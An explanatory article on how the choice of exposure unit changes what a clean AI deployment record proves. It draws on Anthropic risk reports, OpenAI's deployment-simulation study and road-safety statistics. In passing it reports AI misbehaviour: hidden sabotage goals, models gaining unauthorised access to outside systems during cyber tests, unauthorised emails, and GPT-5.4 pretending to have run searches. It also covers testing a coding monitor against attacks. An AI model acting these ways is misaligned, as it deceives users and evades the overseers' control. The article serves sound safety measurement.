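# Units of exposure for counting AI deployment experience

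## Why does a clean deployment record need a unit of exposure?

A deployment record is what people know about an AI model's behaviour in real use, including how much it was used. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, treat these records as evidence about safety. They reason that if many people have used a model and nobody has caught it sabotaging their work, it probably has no settled inclination to do so. The strength of this evidence depends on the amount of use, which has to be measured in some unit. One can count messages, conversations, users, hours of running time or occasions on which sabotage was possible, and each gives a different number for the same months of use. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened, and the unit of exposure is what one counts to measure it.

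### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sets out this reasoning in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. One risk it covers is sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic asks whether Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that it would pursue across many situations while hiding them.

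Anthropic believes that its earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, have been deployed "widely enough", including in "relatively high-stakes use ...", that such goals would probably have produced warning signs. No signs appeared, and Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so Anthropic concludes that the newer model very likely lacks such goals too.

This argument has two steps. The first is from the absence of warning signs to a conclusion about the earlier model, and the second is from that model to its successor. Exposure matters to the first step, but the second depends on how similar the two models are, which no amount of use can establish.

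Anthropic limits the argument to cases where the earlier model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and where the company had "significant visibility into its use" while researchers inside and outside the company were actively looking for trouble. Anthropic also concedes that a misaligned model might behave well for many months because it could not risk being detected, in which case good behaviour would prove little. The company finds this very unlikely in models at or below the current frontier. The argument is one part of a larger case, and much of the rest comes from simulated tests and limits on the model's ability to deceive.

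Deployment evidence played a smaller role at first. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) left out most of what it had learned since the model's release, because it wanted an analysis that would carry over to later models. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, was an outside reviewer of the report. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities and partly because of "experience with previous models".

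Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives this argument "less overall weight" than before when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to a small set of outside customers. The argument is that earlier models lacked the skill to hide coherent misaligned goals "reliably across high volume usage", so warning signs should have surfaced. Anthropic discounts it because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Another billion conversations with Opus 4.6 would not have removed this discount, because it applies entirely to the inference from one model to the next.

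The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still uses the argument, but in a narrower role. It is now Claim 3.1, one of four supports for the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in Claude Mythos 5 and in an internal system that the company calls Model 2. The report calls misalignment pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that one would expect to see it in training or testing. Experience with earlier models alone supports only "unlikely", and Anthropic relies on all four supports to reach "very unlikely". Anthropic addresses misalignment that appears only in particular contexts under a separate claim. It also lists, as a limitation of the whole analysis, that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case one model's record would no longer be a guide to the next model's behaviour.

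Outsiders have been fairly receptive to this part of the case. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light and accepts the first two parts of Claim 3.1, but worries that Anthropic relies too heavily on the third. He also doubts that the company would notice problems as readily as it thinks, since it had overlooked a long series of test runs with unintended internet access. METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review is based solely on the internal version of the August report, so any figure for past use had to come from Anthropic's text or from public knowledge. Anthropic has become less sure of the overall conclusion. In a later assessment, of Claude Fable 5.1, it rates the risk of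 catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

### How wide is "widely enough"?

Anthropic's appendices contain no count of external use, whether in users, conversations, messages, tokens or hours. In the appendix that explains the February argument at greater length, where a count would most naturally appear, the company writes that Opus 4.5 and other earlier models "have been deployed extremely widely externally". An inventory of models a few pages later describes Opus 4.6 as having "many users and many use cases".

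Anthropic notes that researchers cited its paper on Constitutional AI, a method for training models to follow written principles, more than 1,000 times in 2025, and that "Claude" appears in over 900 posts from the past year on the forum LessWrong. The company offers these counts as rough indicators of how many people study its models, and admits that they overstate the work that looks directly for misalignment. It estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are doing such work at any time. These figures measure the effort spent looking for misalignment, but not how much behaviour there was to examine.

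The appendix also gives a count of alerts without the total number of actions monitored. An automated monitor of the company's internal coding work raises on the order of 10,000 alerts a week, before a filter removes the common kinds of false alarm. That would be one alert for every ten actions if the monitor covered 100,000 actions a week, but one for every 100,000 if it covered a billion. Without the total, a reader cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, or whether a monthly rise in alerts reflects worse behaviour or heavier use.

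A clean record has the same problem, but it is harder to notice because the rate is zero whatever the denominator. Suppose that a model with misaligned goals would show some sign of them in one conversation in a million, on average. After 100,000 conversations, there would still be a 90% chance of having seen no sign, so a clean record would be almost worthless as evidence. After 10 million, that chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000, and a clean record would be nearly decisive. Whether a model has been used "widely enough" therefore depends on how the number of conversations compares with the rarity of the sign, and both are missing from the February argument.

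Nobody doubts that Claude has had a very large number of ordinary conversations, but it is unclear how many were high-stakes uses, where a model with dangerous goals might have had something to gain. Those could be a tiny share of the total. If Anthropic had published a count of all conversations, the record would have looked more substantial, but readers still would not have known how many high-stakes uses it included.

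### Exposure, failure and propensity

A failure is one occurrence of the misbehaviour that a claim is about, so the claim has to specify that misbehaviour before anyone starts counting. Anthropic reports that in pre-release tests, Opus 4.6 in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, but the company does not regard such behaviour as a sign of dangerous hidden goals. A model can therefore have a clean record for sabotage even if it has overstepped its instructions, and theDESCRIPTION "no serious incidents" does not distinguish between the two kinds of misbehaviour.

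The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of exposure. "One in a million" could be one failure per million messages or one per million users, and a single user may send thousands of messages.

Deciding what to count as exposure is harder than it looks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search by Anthropic that illustrates this, although the search mostly concerned tests and training rather than deployment. Anthropic carried it out this year, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched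 roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which looks about 2,500 times safer. Both rates use transcripts as the unit, and the difference comes from how many of those transcripts gave the model any chance to commit the act. For someone who wants to know how often Claude breaks into real systems when a cyber exercise leaves them accessible, the larger pool mostly adds transcripts in which Claude had no such opportunity.

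A failure rate depends on how often a model gets the chance to misbehave, so it differs from a propensity, which is the model's tendency to misbehave when it could. (Propensity also differs from ability, since a model may be able to delete a database but almost never inclined to.) If a model has the chance to commit some act in one conversation in 10,000, and takes that chance one time in ten, the failure rate is one per 100,000 conversations. If the same model is moved to a job where the chance comes up in every conversation, the failure rate becomes one in ten, even though the propensity hasn't changed. Arguments about a model's goals are about propensity, but a deployment record provides, at best, a failure rate.

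### What a run without failures rules out

A record with zero failures puts an easily calculated upper limit on the failure rate, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one unit of use, and suppose that n units have passed without one. The chance that a single unit passes cleanly is 1 − p, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. A small p makes a clean run likely and a large p makes it unlikely. The convention is to look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

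(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the zero-failure bound, also called the rule of three. It is the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no failures in n units. The exact value is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), but the difference matters only when n is small.

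The February report describes, for example, how Anthropic tested its coding monitor on 37 simulated attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Each was a trajectory, the full record of one agent's run on a task, including the actions it took through software. The monitor flagged all 37. Here a failure is a missed attack and the unit is a trajectory, so the bound is 3/37, or about 8% (7.8% by the exact formula). A monitor that missed one such attack in thirteen would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. In another test, the monitor flagged all 5 real transcripts that staff had edited by hand to contain an attack. The exact bound there is 45%, but the shortcut gives 60%, so the full formula is better when there are only a handful of trials. It is a little odd that the report gives sample sizes for the monitor's tests, which let anyone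 calculate such a bound, but describes the deployment record of the models themselves with an adverb instead of a count.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n, because that probability would also depend on what one believed beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be a thousand times lower without the record showing it.

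With no failures in n units, the 95% ceiling on the failure rate is about 3/n. A developer who wants to support a rate below one in a million therefore needs about 3 million clean units, and a claim ten times as strict needs ten times as many. A single failure raises the ceiling to about 4.7/n, which is a smaller increase than people tend to assume.

An agent may run for hours without a natural break, so its exposure doesn't divide into separate trials and its failure rate has to be measured per hour. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the number of failures in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, again about 3, so the upper bound on λ is about 3/T. After a thousand agent-hours (hours of clock time during which one agent is running) without a failure, the upper bound is about 3 failures per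 thousand agent-hours.

Both forms assume that the units are independent, that the chance of failure stays constant, and that the conditions of future use match those of the record. They also assume that someone would have noticed a failure, which depends on how much of the use anyone monitored. A successor model changes the conditions, so the arithmetic cannot support extending the record of Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, however large n is.

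The formula accepts any unit, so it can return a bound per message or per user, depending on which is counted. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the bound per message will be far smaller because there are more messages than users.

### How a unit can reverse a ranking

A system that looks safer in one unit can look less safe in another, as transport statistics show. The best-known comparison uses British figures from the 1990s. The journalist Roger Ford published them in the magazine *Modern Railways* in October 2000, drawing on a survey by the government's transport department.

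| Passenger deaths per billion | Bus | Air |
|---|---|---|
| journeys | 4.3 | 117 |
| hours | 11.1 | 30.8 |
| kilometres | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Flying was about 27 times as deadly as taking the bus per journey and nearly three times as deadly per hour, but the bus was eight times as deadly per kilometre. The comparison changes from row to row because the average flight is much longer and faster than the average bus ride. Dividing one row by another gives an average flight of about 2,300 kilometres in just under four hours, and an average bus ride of 11 kilometres in about 23 minutes.

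Which of these figures to use depends on the question. Someone choosing how to travel between two cities has a fixed distance to cover, so the rate per kilometre is the sensible guide. The rate per journey is better for someone who wants to know how likely they are to survive today's trip, whatever trip it is. A good unit should also reflect where the danger arises, when that is known. Fatal air accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so a flight of twice the length is nowhere near twice as dangerous, and a rate per kilometre misleadingly spreads the risk over the whole route.

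AI systems differ from one another at least as much as buses and aeroplanes do. A chat assistant may answer a question in a few seconds, while an agent may work through a task for hours and take hundreds of actions. An agent could easily look worse than the assistant per conversation and better per action. Time since release doesn't measure the amount of use, even though the release date is widely known, because a model could have ten testers or ten million customers in the same month. The candidate units below measure use more directly.

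- **Messages:** the number of turns, a turn being one user message and the model's response to it.
- **Conversations:** the number of separate exchanges, each of which may run to one turn or to hundreds.
- **Users:** the number of people or accounts that have used the model, whether once or every day.
- **Tokens:** the number of word fragments that the model reads or writes.
- **Tool calls:** the number of actions that the model takes through software, such as running a command or sending an email.
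- **Agent-hours:** the clock time during which agents are running, added up over all of them.
- **Opportunities:** the number of situations in which the model could have committed the misbehaviour in question and might have had reason to.

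## How much does the estimate change when the unit changes?

The choice of unit always changes the failure rate that a record with no failures supports, but it doesn't always change the number of failures to prepare for, which matters most to a developer planning next year's use. If next year's use differs from last year's only in amount, every unit gives the same forecast. The forecasts diverge when people start using the model differently, and the gap can be enormous.

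### When every unit gives the same forecast

Suppose that a chat assistant has completed n units of use without a failure. At 95% confidence, its failure rate is at most about 3/n per unit. If the developer expects m further units, the upper bound on the expected number of future failures is

(3/n) × m = 3 × (m/n).

The 3 in this formula is the upper bound on the expected number of failures in a period of use as large as the past record, and it stays the same whether one measures that record in conversations, tokens or minutes. The unit affects only the fraction m/n, the ratio of future use to past use.

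If the assistant has had 10 million conversations of 2,000 tokens each without a failure, the upper bound is 3 failures per 10 million conversations, or 3 per 20 billion tokens. The rate per token is 2,000 times smaller and would look better to the public. If the number of customers then triples and their habits stay the same, the developer expects 30 million conversations, or 60 billion tokens. The upper bound is 9 failures by either count, because the smaller rate per token is multiplied by a proportionally larger number of tokens.

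Two units give different forecasts only if the ratio between them changes. If future conversations are 500 times as long as past ones, the forecast by tokens is 500 times the forecast by conversations. If customers use a product in much the same way from year to year, its developer can therefore pick whichever unit is easiest to count.

### A worked example: from chat to agents

Imagine a developer whose model has no recorded case of a particular misbehaviour in 10 million chat conversations with 1 million users. The average conversation used 2,000 tokens, 0.1 tool calls and 1 minute of running time. The model had an opportunity to commit that misbehaviour in 5 of every 100,000 conversations. The developer now plans to offer the same model as an agent. It expects 100,000 runs by 10,000 users, with an average of 1 million tokens, 200 tool calls and 2 hours of running time per run, and it expects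 1 run in 100 to offer an opportunity. These numbers are all invented. Each run counts as one conversation.

| Unit | Clean record | Planned use | Planned use ÷ record | Upper bound on expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation or run | 10 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| User | 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Agent-hour | about 167,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Opportunity | 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
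| Token | 20 billion | 100 billion | 5 | 15 |
| Tool call | 1 million | 20 million | 20 | 60 |

The highest forecast is 2,000 times the lowest, although the model, the record and the plan are the same in every row. Measured in conversations, the planned use is a hundredth of the use the model has already completed without a failure, and the upper bound on the chance of any failure is 3%. Measured in tool calls, the planned use is twenty times the past record, and the upper bound is a failure in about one run in 1,700.

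The factor of 2,000 arises because an average run has 2,000 times as many tool calls as an average conversation (200 against 0.1). It also has 500 times as many tokens, 200 times as many opportunities and 120 times as much running time. Since the developer plans a hundredth as many runs as it had conversations, each forecast is 0.03 multiplied by one of these factors. Counting conversations gives the same forecast as counting users because the number of conversations per user stays at ten.

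Each row also rests on a different assumption about where failures come from. The forecast by conversation is right if a two-hour run with 200 tool calls is no more likely to go wrong than a one-minute chat. That is hard to believe for sabotage, but it might hold for a failure that depends only on how the user phrases the first request. The forecast by tool call is right if every call carries the same small chance of failure, whether it reads a file or deletes one. With any unit, the bound still depends on other assumptions, such as that units are independent and that the model behaves the same way in high-stakes work as in ordinary chat.

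The row for opportunities is the most relevant to the argument about hidden goals, because a model with such goals could act on them only when it had the chance. It is also the least certain row, because somebody has to estimate the number of opportunities, whereas the developer can read the number of tool calls from its logs. If the chats had contained 100 opportunities instead of 500, the upper bound would rise from 6 failures to 30.

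### Is the largest number the safest choice?

A developer who did not know which unit was right could prepare for 60 failures and feel fairly safe, because the right upper bound is no higher than 60 as long as one of the six units is correct. That may be good enough for deciding how many people should be on hand to investigate incidents.

Taking the largest figure is still a poor way to find out what the record shows. The ceiling of 60 follows from one assumption about how failures arise, and if that assumption is false, 60 may be too low. The largest figure also depends on which units somebody thought to list. Suppose the agent will send emails and the chat assistant never sent any. The past exposure in emails is zero, so the record places no upper limit on the number of failures. With enough imagination, one can always find a unit with no past exposure, so always taking the largest figure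 would make every record useless.

No unit is always the most cautious. If the example is reversed, a developer with 100,000 clean agent runs plans 10 million short chats. The upper bound is 0.15 failures when counting by tool call and 300 when counting by conversation. A company that chose tool calls because they gave the most pessimistic forecast for agents would get the most optimistic forecast for chat.

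Excessive caution also has drawbacks. The developer might withhold a useful product, or review tool calls when it should have focused on the few runs with something at stake. A high ceiling can also make later results look better than they are. If the agents then committed five failures, a developer that had announced a ceiling of 60 could call the year a success, even though five would be close to the most that the old record allowed when counted by opportunities.

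### How to test a unit

A unit suits a type of failure if the expected number of failures rises in proportion to it. With some failures to study, one can test this. First, divide the record into slices that differ in how much use they contain, such as customers, products or weeks. Count the exposure x in each slice and the number of failures. Then fit the line

ln(expected failures) = a + b × ln(x).

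The slope b is the result of interest. If b is 1, doubling the exposure doubles the expected failures, so the failure rate per unit is constant, as the zero-failure bound assumes. If b is 0.5, doubling the exposure raises expected failures by only 41%, and a forecast that assumes proportionality will be too high for heavier use. If b is above 1, the forecast will be too low. The model uses the logarithm of the expected number of failures rather than the observed number because some slices will have no failures, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Statisticians usually fit the model by Poisson regression, or by negative binomial regression when the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.

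The right forecast depends on the slope at which failures per session rise with the number of tool calls in the session. With a slope of 0, extra tool calls add no risk, and the forecast by conversation, 0.03, is right. With a slope of 1, the forecast by tool call, 60, is right. With a slope of 0.5, the upper bound would be about 1.3 failures, which none of the six units in the table gives.

Road-safety researchers have fitted this line many times, using the daily number of vehicles on a stretch of road as the exposure. *Traffic volume and crashes* (Høye and Hesjevoll, 2020) combined the results of 118 studies containing 521 such models. The pooled slope for all crashes was 0.875, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.923. At that slope, a road with ten times the traffic of another would have about 7.5 times the crashes, so the risk per vehicle would be a quarter lower.

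That average conceals two quite different patterns:

| Type of crash | Pooled slope | Effect of doubling traffic on crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 0.875 | 83% more |
| Involving several vehicles | 1.210 | 131% more |
| Involving one vehicle | 0.552 | 47% more |
| Fatal | 0.777 | 71% more |

Vehicles have more chances to collide with each other on a busy road, and in theory those chances grow faster than the traffic. Single-vehicle crashes are common on quiet roads, where Høye and Hesjevoll mention monotony and boredom as typical causes. *Safety-in-numbers* (Elvik and Bjørnskau, 2017) reviews research on a similar question about pedestrians and cyclists. The phrase means that accidents increase proportionally less than traffic.

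An overall slope near 1 is weaker support for a unit than it seems. A mixture of failures with slopes of 0.6 and 1.2 could produce it, even though neither kind is proportional to exposure, and forecasts would be wrong once the mixture changed. Høye and Hesjevoll warn of this problem when a crash model is applied to roads with a different mix of crash types from the roads it was fitted to. Even within a single crash type, they found more variation between models than chance could explain, so a pooled slope is an average, and the slope in a particular setting may differ.

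Differences in road design also weaken the comparison between roads. Busy roads tend to be wider and straighter, and many have a barrier between opposing traffic, so part of their lower risk per vehicle may come from better engineering. The customers who use an AI agent most heavily could likewise supervise it best. The slope across customers would then understate how much incidents rise when one customer doubles its use.

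Two further problems matter more for AI records than for roads. First, tool calls, tokens and running time tend to rise together, so all of them may show a slope near 1 in the same data. To separate them, a developer needs data in which they diverge, such as long runs with few actions and short runs with many, and can then put both units into one model to see which one still predicts failures. Second, the records may cover too narrow a range of use. A record of chats shows how failures grow from zero to perhaps a dozen tool calls, but the developer in the example needs to know what happens at 200. On roads the slope tends to be higher where traffic is heavier, so a line fitted to light use may not extend to heavy use.

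### Minor failures as stand-ins

This test doesn't work on a record with no failures, because a count of zero in every slice fits any slope equally well. The developer instead has to use a less serious misbehaviour that did occur, such as an agent exceeding its instructions without doing much harm.

The substitution requires minor and serious failures to grow with exposure in the same way, which is most plausible when they have the same cause. The two kinds don't have to be equally common. If minor failures are a thousand times as frequent, that changes only the constant a, not the slope.

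The road evidence for this assumption is mixed. Høye and Hesjevoll found no systematic difference in slope between crashes that injured someone and crashes that only damaged property. Few studies compared more severe outcomes, but all four that measured both fatal and injury crashes on the same roads found a lower slope for fatal crashes, and all three that separated serious from slight injuries found a lower slope for serious ones.

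The mix of crash types also changes with severity. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) examined freeway crashes in five US urban areas. Rear-end crashes made up 45% to 53% of police-recorded crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones, while single-vehicle crashes rose from 6–12% of recorded crashes to 21–26% of fatal ones. The paper warns that a system's performance in minor crashes "may not be predictive of high-severity outcomes".

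The same doubt applies with more force to an AI model's hidden goals. Most minor failures by an agent are probably mistakes, which plausibly accumulate with the number of actions, whereas deliberate sabotage would depend on opportunity and motive. A slope test on minor failures could give a slope of 1 for tool calls and lead the developer to measure exposure to sabotage in tool calls, a unit suited to mistakes. Anthropic does not treat an unauthorised email as a sign of dangerous goals, which suggests that the way minor failures increase with exposure is a poor guide to how sabotage would.

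### Why a mile is not always the same unit

Self-driving cars provide one of the best-known uses of the zero-failure bound. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they were reliable. They were writing for RAND, an American policy research organisation. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of their report, the rate they wanted to demonstrate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly that of human drivers in the United States. A failure is a death and the unit is a mile, so the required distance is

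3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles,

with no deaths along the way. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. They put the required distance at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. The 275 million miles would show only that the cars were probably no worse than the average driver, and showing that they are better would take more miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a fleet with 25% fewer fatal freeway crashes than human drivers would need between 8.4 and 21.4 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference. The range for all crashes that police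 record is 21 to 75 million miles, which is why researchers keep returning to minor crashes despite the problem with stand-ins.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) mentions an analysis of more than 220 million miles without a human driver. The company says this is enough to show fewer serious injuries, but that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

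In the figure of 275 million miles, every mile counts equally. But in 2023 the American death rate per mile was 2.7 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, according to national statistics that Scanlon and colleagues cite. Surface streets are all roads other than freeways, so they have the junctions and most of the pedestrians. Suppose that a self-driving car drove n miles without a death, all on freeways, and that surface streets are 2.7 times as dangerous for it too. The ceiling of 3/n deaths per mile on freeways would become 8.1/n on surface streets, and the car would need 2.7 times as many freeway miles to support the same claim about surface streets.

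The kind of road can also distort a comparison with human drivers. In the areas that *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* covers, drivers had between 1.7 and 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A self-driving system that used only freeways would therefore look safer than it was when compared with an average for all roads, and one that used only city streets would look less safe. Location has a similar effect. Drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix, so a car that crashed at Atlanta's rate in Phoenix would have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as the drivers around it.

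Researchers outside Waymo make the same correction. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left interstates and freeways out of the human figures because driverless Waymos did not use such roads between 2021 and 2024. They found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. They could not make this comparison for other companies because only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage but cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

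The institute's study did not adjust for time of day because its data on human mileage were not broken down by hour. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, tried to adjust for it in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They took 127 million of Waymo's driverless miles in four areas and combined human crash records with data on when people drive. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human drivers crashed 2.67 to 6.23 times as often per mile as they did on average, depending on the place and the severity of the crash. Waymo's taxis do an unusually large share of their driving at such hours. Human drivers who drove in the same places and at the same times as the taxis would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population.

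Waymo's vehicles were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than this adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%. Waymo made the adjustment and benefits from it, but the benefit comes from the hours its taxis work. The same adjustment would make a fleet that avoided driving at night look worse.

The adjusted comparison in effect replaces the plain mile with a mile weighted by how often human drivers crash in that place and at that hour, so a mile through a city centre at 2 a.m. on a Sunday counts for several miles on a weekday morning. The adjustment changed the benchmark by less than a factor of two, because a taxi's miles and a commuter's miles are fairly similar. The hypothetical move from chat to agents changed the estimate by a factor of 2,000, and there is no record comparable to a century of crash statistics for working out how much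 each kind of AI use should count.

An AI developer can avoid some of the difficulty by using only records of the same kind of use it plans, much as the road researchers set freeways aside. Suppose that the clean record in the example had also included 20,000 agent runs of the kind now planned. Using only those runs, the developer would get an upper bound of 15 expected failures in the next 100,000 runs. It would get the same bound by tool call, by token and by agent-hour, because the ratios between the units would be the same in the past and planned runs. It would need 100,000 clean runs, as many as it plans to sell, to bring the bound down to 3.

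## What do counts by message, conversation and user show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each studied more than a million conversations to find out how often their models misbehave or how often something worrying happens. OpenAI counted turns in its largest study and users in an earlier one, while Anthropic counted conversations. A user has conversations and a conversation has turns, but simple multiplication converts one rate into another correctly only if failures are spread evenly across turns, and often they are not.

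### Measuring failures by turn

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with a model that is already in use. Keep each conversation up to the chosen user message and delete everything after it.
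2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind, and have another model apply it to the responses. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The graders judge only the last response in a conversation, so failures in earlier responses don't count. Williams and colleagues therefore give their rates per 100,000 assistant turns, where an assistant turn is one response from the model.

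The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each conversation seems to have supplied one graded response, so the exposure is about 1.3 million turns, even though the conversations contain many more. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

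For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing a tool's output. The team finalized its forecasts before looking at the results, although it had improved the method after the model's release.

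Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a category and a release. This is a good result, but it is easy to overinterpret. The categories range from a few failures per 100,000 turns to a few hundred, so a method can get a high correlation by telling common failures from rare ones. The correlation would also still have been 0.91 if every forecast had been five times too low, because a correlation on a log scale ignores errors by a constant factor.

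On the study's main statistical test, the simulation did no better than a simpler forecast that assumed each failure would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. But the simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer forecast of 11.0. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a forecast of 1.7 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 responses, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated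 and real environments. They estimate that without such mismatches, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Turns are a convenient unit for this kind of work because a model writes one response at a time, so a developer can give two models the same conversation and compare their next responses. Looking at a single response misses how a user and a model influence each other over an hour, although the team reports that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts in early experiments.

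### How rare a failure could this study detect?

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT above a rate of about 0.003% of turns, and their search of real conversations found none. The threshold illustrates how the zero-failure bound rises when a single case might go unnoticed.

The researchers assumed that their search would pick up any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average in a sample of this size will occur fewer than ten times with a probability of about 0.5%. The threshold is therefore

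20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000 turns, or 0.00286%.

The zero-failure bound for the same sample would be 3 ÷ 700,000, or about 0.43 per 100,000. It is nearly seven times lower because it assumes that somebody would have recognised the first case.

Two members of the team apply the more lenient standard, which requires only one case, in a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 responses, so they reach practically the same threshold with a seventh of the data. Requiring only one case is reasonable for a failure that already has a name and a grading instruction, but a single odd response among 100,000 would be easy to overlook if nobody had thought of that failure beforehand.

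There is little evidence that ten cases are enough either. The search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is one example of a fairly common behaviour.

They also warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Grading single responses instead of whole conversations makes a miss even more likely. If graders checked every response, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If each conversation has ten responses and graders check only one, the chance is about 1%.

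### Why long conversations count for more

A random sample of turns includes more from long conversations than a random sample of conversations would, because a conversation with 50 turns has 25 times as many chances of being selected as one with two.

Suppose that of every 100 conversations, 90 have two turns and ten have 50. The ten long ones contain 74% of the turns. Suppose also that the model fails once per 100,000 turns in short conversations and ten times per 100,000 in long ones, perhaps because it loses track of its instructions. Sampling turns at random gives a failure rate of 7.6 per 100,000, while picking a random conversation and then a random turn within it gives 1.9.

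Both rates are correct. The first is right for forecasting total failures, because it can be multiplied by the number of responses the model will write. The second describes a response in a typical conversation, and most conversations in the example are short. A developer that used the second rate to plan for next year's volume would expect only a quarter of the actual failures.

OpenAI's researchers have used both kinds of sampling. To see whether outsiders without access to private logs could use the same method, they tested it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They picked conversations at random and regenerated the last response in each, so a chat with two turns had the same weight as one with fifty. According to Sheahan and Carroll, about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns. Forecasts from WildChat missed the realised rates by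 an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The researchers attribute the difference to WildChat being less like current use. Some of it may come from the change in sampling, because even an up-to-date collection would underrepresent long conversations if sampled this way.

### From turns to conversations and users

If each turn fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k turns is

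1 − (1 − p)^k.

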